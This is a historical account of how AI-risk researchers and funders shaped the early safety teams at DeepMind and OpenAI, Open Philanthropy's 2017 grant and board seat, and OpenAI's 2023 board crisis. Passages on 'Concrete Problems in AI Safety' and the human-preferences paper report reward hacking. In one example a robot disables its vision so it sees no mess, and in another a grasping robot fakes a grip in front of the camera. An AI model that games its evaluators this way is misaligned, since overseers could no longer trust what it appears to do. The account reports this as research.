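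The supply of people mattered even though DeepMind was already convinced that safety mattered. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in 2018, Leike said that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, but that too few of them were excited about safety. An outside institute could do more about this shortage than about a lack of money or permission, and each suitable person whom the AI risk community interested in safety could noticeably enlarge the team. Other institutions later provided candidates too. Rohin Shah, who came from Russell's centre at Berkeley, was leading the company's work on AGI safety and alignment when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025.

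FHI may have done more to produce such people through its public writing than through its meetings with DeepMind. In 2006 it helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on rationality and the future. The blog gave rise to LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationality community, which Krakovna later joined. Leike did not name the websites he had read in 2012, but few others covered the subject at the time. *Superintelligence* then reached a far larger audience. None of this writing was aimed specifically at DeepMind, and FHI shared the credit for much of it with Yudkowsky and MIRI.

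In FHI's final report, Sandberg was fairly restrained about the institute's influence. He wrote that its researchers had helped to make technical AI safety credible by taking part in AI conferences, but that on many of its topics FHI was "not the only early actor", and that outside associates had often done most of the work of building the field. He thought one of FHI's main contributions was to give researchers a stable place to work and meet. His account fits what happened at DeepMind. Without FHI, the company would probably still have had a safety team within a year or two, led by Legg and including Orseau and Krakovna, though it might have had to look harder for someone like Leike.

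## OpenAI's first safety researchers

OpenAI's founders, like DeepMind's, worried about advanced AI before they started their company. But OpenAI had no safety team when they announced the lab in December 2015. The team began with Dario Amodei, who arrived in July 2016, and Paul Christiano, who joined full time in January 2017. Both had been part of the AI risk community for years, and both disagreed with MIRI about how likely disaster was and how to prevent it.

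### The founders' reasons

Early in 2015, Altman published *Technology predictions*, a blog post listing experts' mistaken dismissals of space travel and nuclear energy. The last item was the view, which he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was "prima facie ridiculous". In a two-part post from the same period, he called such intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Like Bostrom, whose book he recommended, he thought it might wipe people out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

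Altman wanted governments to monitor anyone getting close to such a machine. Beyond a certain point, they might require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He admitted that nobody knew how to make most of this work. It would take a huge amount of technical research, almost entirely separate from the research making AI more capable, and he thought it should start immediately. MIRI and FHI had been saying much the same for years.

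Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, and Amodei, whom he singled out ("especially Dario"). He was therefore taking advice from the AI risk community months before he proposed a lab. This does not prove that they persuaded him, because he may have been worried before he showed them the drafts.

Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk in May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails released in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf. In June he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and proposed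 five people to govern the project, including Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

Musk replied, "Agree on all". He had accepted a plan for a rival lab about two months before he attended DeepMind's safety board meeting at SpaceX, so he can't have got the idea at that meeting.

Altman's proposal didn't mention that one more competitor might speed everybody up, a worry Tallinn later had about Anthropic. Altman had also drafted a letter calling for regulation, but he told Musk he would hold it back until the lab was under way.

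Musk mainly feared that one company would control the technology. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders wanted to prevent such control by spreading AI widely, which alarmed some people who worried about accidents. *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the rationality community, told a parable in which the world's elites prevent any country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending building instructions to every household, and everyone is dead within a week.

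Someone sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous group with enough computers. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building such a system. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

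Altman had also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. MIRI had been talking to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, while they assembled the team, and wrote in *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that it looked forward to working with them. But the founders' emails that winter were mostly about hiring machine-learning researchers before someone else did. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. OpenAI still had nobody whose main job was to work on safety.

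### Amodei's quarrel with MIRI

Amodei was a biophysicist at Stanford in October 2013, when he, Karnofsky and the doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt questioned MIRI about its strategy. MIRI (2014) described the three critics as members of the effective altruism community. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky opens by saying that he often complained to Amodei and Steinhardt that MIRI's strategy was bad.

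Some of the disagreement was about the danger itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that maximises smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought people could probably build a system that only answered questions, and that examining its internal workings should not be too hard. Yudkowsky thought building one would be very hard, and that its workings would be opaque at first.

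They also disagreed about how hard it was to get people to do useful work on safety. Karnofsky and Amodei believed it was fairly easy, while Yudkowsky said it was hard. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description would be enough for academics, who are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve half or more of each problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else.

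Steinhardt discussed the subject again with Muehlhauser in January 2014. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), he said the institute's bigger difficulty with other researchers might be cultural distance. He would start with the harm that badly engineered systems cause, and point out that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper that took a similar approach, but some people had not been excited by it.

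Amodei then joined Baidu, where he helped lead the development of the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2, and later moved to Google Brain. By then he was one of the very few people who were both successful machine-learning researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. In June 2016, he and Steinhardt published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four co-authors. It was the kind of paper the two had told MIRI would work.

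### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system. Its six authors were Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI.

They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

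| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective omits things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disables its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too expensive to check often | Should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can't ask about every object |
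| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike its training | Uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor |

Amodei and colleagues then discussed possible solutions and why the obvious ones fail. For example, a designer could try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to the room since the start, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the system represents the world, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

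Another idea was to limit the robot's power to affect its surroundings. One existing measure of that power is how much information an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of power, because the agent can either press it or not.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used terms that machine-learning researchers already knew, such as reward function, exploration and training distribution, so they could read it without learning MIRI's vocabulary or accepting any claim about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They proposed experiments that a doctoral student could begin immediately, such as training a speech recogniser to report how likely it is to be wrong when given noise or an unfamiliar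 accent. They discussed FHI and MIRI in a short passage on the "futurist community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

Several of the ideas in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nevertheless came from the AI risk community. Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as a general form of "wireheading", or reward tampering, which MIRI had studied. They noted that Stuart Armstrong of FHI had discussed a version of the side-effects problem in 2012. Christiano's FLI grant supported his part of the work, and the authors thanked Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, among others. Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper in a blog post of the same title, where he disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The AI risk community had a large part in writing the paper, but it came out as research from Google, OpenAI and two leading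 universities.

Researchers still commonly cite the five problems, which suggests that Amodei was right in 2013 about how to interest academics. Yudkowsky could reply that the academics had taken up an easier subject. Making a speech recogniser more reliable does not necessarily help to control a machine cleverer than its designers. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic difficulties to persist as AI improved, but could not show that they would.

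Others found the list too narrow to cover present-day harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the definitions with real cases and looks for aspects of the harm that such frameworks miss. A classification based on flaws in technical design is bound to miss some. For example, it helps little when a company buys a well-designed system and uses it for a job it should not be doing.

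### Two arrivals

In OpenAI's *Team update August*, Brockman and Jie Tang introduced Amodei as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he joined OpenAI because it had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research.

He still disagreed with MIRI. He did not think that powerful AI would destroy humanity by default, or that preventing this required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem, though he saw no reason in principle why it could not happen if the makers of a sufficiently powerful system handled safety badly enough. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make such systems safe would become clear as they got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never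 a fire. In the same month, jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarised his view that the most valuable safety research would also help with current problems and could proceed in the same way as other machine-learning research.

Christiano had closer ties to the AI risk organisations. In 2016 he spoke about training an aligned reinforcement-learning agent at the series that MIRI and FHI ran in Berkeley, as MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) records. Jan Leike, who joined DeepMind later that year, also spoke there. Christiano did some of his work on *Concrete Problems* at OpenAI, at least six months before the lab hired him full time. He kept his ties to the AI risk organisations after joining, and Bergal (2019) described him as a member of OpenAI's safety team and an FHI research associate.

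He too was more hopeful than MIRI. According to Bergal, he saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism about AI. He also thought that people who were unworried at the time might become worried as AI approached human ability.

OpenAI's first safety researchers were relatively optimistic, which probably made them easier to hire. They thought the problem was serious but manageable, and they wanted to study it on the systems the lab was already training. Researchers who believed that OpenAI's hope of building general AI would almost certainly end in disaster would have had little reason to apply.

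### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper on one of the five problems, the high cost of human oversight. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They trained agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't easily describe it in code.

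Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, and an agent may take thousands of hours to learn a task, which is more than anyone can watch. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what a person would like, and used its predictions as the reward.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from what the agent has done, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model then learns from those choices. Its rule for clips A and B is:

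P(person prefers A) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Here R(A) is the total reward the model predicts over all the steps in clip A. If both clips have the same total, the probability is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B, and the larger penalty changes the model more. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, so that a few careless answers would not distort the result.

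In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do consecutive backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

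The researchers provided the feedback for the backflip themselves. In the more systematic tests, most of the feedback came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human feedback beat a standard agent trained on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

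Some of the failures were of the kind *Concrete Problems* had described. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies never ended. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth. But the method rewards whatever looks good to the evaluator, so it becomes less reliable when a task is too hard for them to judge. Christiano had faced the same difficulty in his FLI project.

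Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from people's ratings or rankings, and said their main contribution was making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Someone else would probably have tried this before long, since the earlier work was public and deep reinforcement learning was improving quickly. The safety researchers did it first because they were looking for a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down.

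Sixteen months after Musk warned Brockman that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world, the two labs' safety researchers were publishing together and planning to continue. It probably helped that Christiano and Leike belonged to the same small circle, and that Legg and Amodei had both been interested in safety for years.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including those in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

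### A team of two, then a few more

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff, so fewer than one in 25 worked mainly on safety. Amodei said a significant fraction of the others were interested in safety work or at least supported it, though they disagreed about how much useful work anyone could do at that early stage.

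Some of those colleagues did safety research without being on the team. Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had helped write *Concrete Problems*. Brown worked on the preferences paper, and Alex Ray co-wrote OpenAI's post about it. None of the three seems to have come from MIRI, FHI or FLI. They may well have read the same books and blogs as people there, but their contributions suggest that OpenAI could draw on ordinary machine-learning researchers for safety work once Amodei and Christiano had given them a project.

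By November 2017 Amodei was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). A year later, Daniel Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that the team had several small projects, each with one or two researchers. It had therefore probably grown to more than three people. Ziegler had joined as a research engineer in mid-2018. He had left a doctorate at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for his interview, mostly by reading papers on deep reinforcement learning and reproducing some of the results. MIRI had also offered him a job. At OpenAI, he was working on using human feedback to train systems that communicate in ordinary language.

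OpenAI's founders would probably have hired safety researchers eventually, since Altman had called for safety research before the lab existed. But they might have struggled to replace Amodei and Christiano. Amodei was one of very few people whom both machine-learning researchers and the AI risk community took seriously, and Christiano had already spent years on the problem that became the team's main project. Both were at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant in 2017, so the grant can't be why they came.

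Around the end of 2020, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

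## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017, two months after Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full time, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to the lab. Open Philanthropy would pay $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, including making AI more capable. As part of the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

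The grant was about 25 times as large as Open Philanthropy's contribution to FLI's 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant largely because its size and structure were so unusual. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed a broader partnership.

OpenAI could hardly have spent that much on safety research alone. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would have paid for about 33 people, but the lab's safety team had only two members that July. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how the whole lab approached safety, so it didn't just offer a smaller grant for a few more researchers.

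### The published reasoning

Open Philanthropy thought only a few organisations would matter much. It was interested in those outside universities and government that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art, and openly aimed to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. The start-up Vicarious might have fitted it too, but it published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

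Open Philanthropy then argued that a close relationship with such a lab would increase the amount of safety work. It expected the labs to become places where people could do this research effectively, especially if universities fell behind. A leading lab's interest would also make the subject more respectable elsewhere and give researchers who cared about safety better jobs to aim for. If transformative AI seemed close, the labs would also influence the policy debate. Open Philanthropy had made much the same field-building argument for FLI's grants to universities.

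Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good on its own, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings. He would encourage alignment research if there was promising work to do, and argue for basic research and detailed study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI and to learn more about AI research.

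Open Philanthropy made such a large grant because it thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events ten or more years away, so it preferred being in a position to respond to many possible situations over backing a particular line of research.

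The forecast about OpenAI was a good one, since the lab released ChatGPT less than six years later. The argument that closeness would lead to influence was weaker. A director can ask questions and cast one vote, and Open Philanthropy did not explain what Karnofsky could do if OpenAI's leaders listened to him but did not change course.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI in the past, sharing some of the doubts about its early plan to spread AI widely. OpenAI had since published material that allowed for secrecy, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It expected new disagreements to arise, but saw the difference in outlook as a reason for the partnership because discussion might improve both sides' thinking.

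### The disclosed ties

Dario Amodei and Christiano, OpenAI's two safety researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published its reasons for the grant.

These ties mattered from the first step of Open Philanthropy's argument, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates. It said it had relied largely on its technical advisers for this judgment, and at least two of them worked at OpenAI. It also consulted safety organisations and other AI labs, but a reader in 2017 could not tell how much of the case came from people whose employer would receive the money.

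The ties also make it harder to tell what the board seat added. Karnofsky could already hear about OpenAI's safety research at home from the two people who did most of it. The seat gave him a vote and regular access to Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the rest of the lab.

### What $30 million meant to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the donors gave far less. The nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, according to a count of its tax filings that TechStory reported. OpenAI's own figures are similar, with less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore between a fifth and a quarter of all donations.

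The grant was also nearly four-fifths as large as Musk's contribution. In a 2023 tweet, Musk claimed he had given about $100 million. He later testified that he had been mistaken and had given $38 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a day-by-day account of the trial of his lawsuit against the lab.

OpenAI needed the money more than Open Philanthropy realised. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, which was twice Open Philanthropy's rate, and he stopped in May 2017. Reid Hoffman later covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that the lab was operating "on a shoestring". It hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge Today's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Good Ventures, the Moskovitz foundation that pays for Open Philanthropy's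 grants, was among the main donors that year.

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. In March, Open Philanthropy had said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because the lab had significant money from other sources, but by the summer OpenAI had lost the largest of them.

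The grant was still tiny compared with what OpenAI needed. OpenAI says its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In 2019 the lab set up a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' profits, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, 33 times what Open Philanthropy had given. So by the time the grant ended, the prospect of a renewal gave Open Philanthropy very little leverage.

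### Ben Hoffman's objection

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's supposed billion, so some people thought it had got a bargain. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. He reasoned that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

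Hoffman worried that people later deciding where to donate or work would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as approval. Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety organisations, so if they did not criticise OpenAI, people might think that everyone knowledgeable agreed. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

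One commenter, a friend of someone closely involved with both organisations, saw no evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement. It had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat for free because it valued his advice, and charged for it only so that it could more easily refuse other groups. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but replied that a donor with a board seat lends an organisation more visible support than someone who drops in to give advice.

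Another commenter correctly pointed out that the billion dollars was only a pledge, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash OpenAI had. This undermines Hoffman's inference that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money. But Hoffman thought it would be worse if the grant did allow OpenAI to expand, because he believed the lab's work increased the danger from AI.

His point about endorsement holds up better than his point about the price. Even some of the grant's later defenders thought its main possible harm was encouraging people in effective altruism to work at OpenAI, including on making its systems more capable. Years of work by talented engineers could easily be worth more to a lab than $30 million, though it is unknown how many of them joined because of the grant.

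### Whether OpenAI needed the grant

By 2023 some people in the AI risk community regretted having helped the labs. Remmelt (2023) asked in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* what would have happened to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic without the community's early money. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the OpenAI grant, has given the most direct answer for that lab. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without that money at effectively zero.

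OpenAI was already 15 months old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the grant did not help found it. Moskovitz thought that without the grant, the lab would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit company before 2019. Other donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed the lab's progress a little, and doubted that it had sped it up.

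Critics found it odd that OpenAI would give Open Philanthropy a board seat if it had equally good offers elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers. He remembered Altman's invitation as friendly, and thought Altman would not have minded if Open Philanthropy had declined. This fits with Altman's behaviour in 2015, when he asked Karnofsky to comment on a draft and wanted Moskovitz to help govern the lab.

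It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have done as well without the grant. One critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result that attracts a very large investor. On these invented odds, the $103 million from other donors would have given OpenAI a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰³), and the grant's $30 million would have raised that to 74%.

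Moskovitz disagreed with this reasoning. He thought that to survive without the grant, OpenAI only had to persuade someone to invest another $30 million on some terms, which it could have done without a spectacular result. He had seen investors make such investments several times at Vicarious, where he was a director. He also noted that OpenAI could in theory have called on its original donors' pledges, though that argument looks weaker now, given how little of the money arrived.

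The grant probably helped OpenAI through two years when money was short. The money was valuable because it came from a donor who wanted neither profit nor control, at a time when Musk was demanding both. But the lab had well-known researchers and rich supporters, so it could probably have raised a similar sum elsewhere, perhaps by seeking investors about a year earlier.

### Karnofsky's years as a director

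Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, used tax filings and archived web pages to work out who the directors were each year.

| Date | Directors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Altman, Brockman, Chris Clark, Karnofsky, Musk, Sutskever | 6 |
| End of 2020 | Altman, Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever, Shivon Zilis | 8 |
| End of 2021 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, McCauley, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Zilis | 9 |
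| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 6 |

Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI's board was probably greatest in early 2018. Musk left the board that February, and for a few weeks the only other directors may have been Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, all founders of the lab. By the end of 2020, Karnofsky was one of eight directors.

Moskovitz also wrote the main public comment on the seat from the funder's side. He said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance in the board's discussions and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He declined to say more, partly because he was unsure what he could legally share. He added that it was generally "pretty tough" with boards "to clearly establish counterfactual influence". Another participant in that discussion recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes,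 which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for it, but thought that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He expected that without OpenAI, another company would have done similar work with less interest in the risks. He said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the lab's early decisions and that this had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that his presence had changed.

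OpenAI created its for-profit company and took Microsoft's first $1 billion while Karnofsky was a director with particular responsibility for governance. These were the most important governance decisions of his time on the board, but his part in them does not seem to be public. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone asked him about agreements that bar former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. He replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and that he had not signed one.

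Some of OpenAI's staff were already willing to argue for caution. Joshua Achiam, later the company's chief futurist, testified about a February 2018 staff meeting where Musk explained why he was leaving. When Achiam told him that racing to build general AI was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues gave him a golden donkey trophy, which Amodei presented, inscribed with a message never to stop being a jackass for safety. A director who encouraged such people may have helped them, but they do not seem to have needed him to raise safety concerns.

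Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years, before deciding whether to renew it. It wanted to know whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations' leaders still agreed. In deciding on renewal, it would consider whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk or was tangibly moving in that direction because of Open Philanthropy's involvement.

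Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any such review. Its page on the grant still had none in April 2024, four years after the three-year term ended. It had promised only to carry out the reviews, so it may have done them privately. However, it published a candid review of its much smaller FLI grant within two years. Confidentiality may explain the difference, since a director cannot freely describe what happens at board meetings. For the same reason, a funder that gains a board seat through a grant may never be able to show the public what influence it gained.

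### From Karnofsky to Toner

Before Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they asked the board to push Altman out, without success. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times article that cites three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was then both a director and Amodei's brother-in-law. Altman could have accused him of favouring his family if he had supported the researchers. But stepping aside would have left the board with only one of its two directors responsible for safety, just when safety researchers wanted its help. How he handled the conflict of interest is not known.

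Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. He had served for about four and a half years, longer than the grant lasted. In 2023 he stepped down as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy to work more directly on AI, and he later joined Anthropic. He has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

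Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her as his successor, and said that Open Philanthropy had bought her seat. A commenter on the timeline objected that the arrangement had covered only three years. Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not forced the other directors to accept her.

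Open Philanthropy's influence was probably indirect by then. Toner knew its staff and shared many of their concerns, but she had no duty to represent it. She and McCauley also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of FHI and got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought that two directors with such similar ties could not vote independently. An equally fair reading is that OpenAI's board finally had more than one member from outside the company who worried seriously about AI risk.

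Toner was also less able than Karnofsky to find out what was happening at OpenAI. Karnofsky was living with two of the lab's researchers when his term began. Toner depended more on what OpenAI's managers chose to tell the board, and has said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

When OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, some supporters thought the 2017 grant had worked. The link is weak, since Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board nearly two years earlier. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. If the total grew 4.2-fold each year, as one estimate of training compute suggested, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of the supply four years later. Fortune (2024) quoted Jan Leike, the alignment team's departing co-leader, as complaining that safety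 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The dismissal of Altman

Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in the first seven months of 2023. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. On 17 November, four of them (Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive, and the board removed Brockman as a director. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

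The three departures made Altman's removal possible. Four votes are a majority only on a board of seven or fewer, so if any two of the members who left had stayed and supported Altman, he would have kept his job. Toner's vote was essential, and she quite likely would not have been on the board without the 2017 grant.

A paper Toner co-wrote, published in October 2023, described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. In May 2024 she said that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. She also said he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. A person familiar with Altman's side said Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

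Altman returned within days after much of the staff objected. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts, while D'Angelo kept his. Toner said the board's decision had been about its ability to supervise the company. Critics of the 2017 grant took the episode as proof that the seat had been worthless. Its defenders answered that the board had removed the head of the leading AI company, and that for a few days it seemed plausible that he would not return. If he had stayed out, many of the same critics would probably have called the $30 million very well spent.

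The crisis showed that the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not run OpenAI if its staff would not accept the decision. Karnofsky had made weekly visits to try to build relationships that might have helped with this, but nobody on the board in 2023 seems to have had enough such relationships. The AI risk community also lost the two outside directors who had been sympathetic to it.

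### The evidence from Musk's lawsuit

The dispute came up again in 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission by enriching themselves through the for-profit company. His lawyers used the former directors' complaints to attack Altman's honesty.

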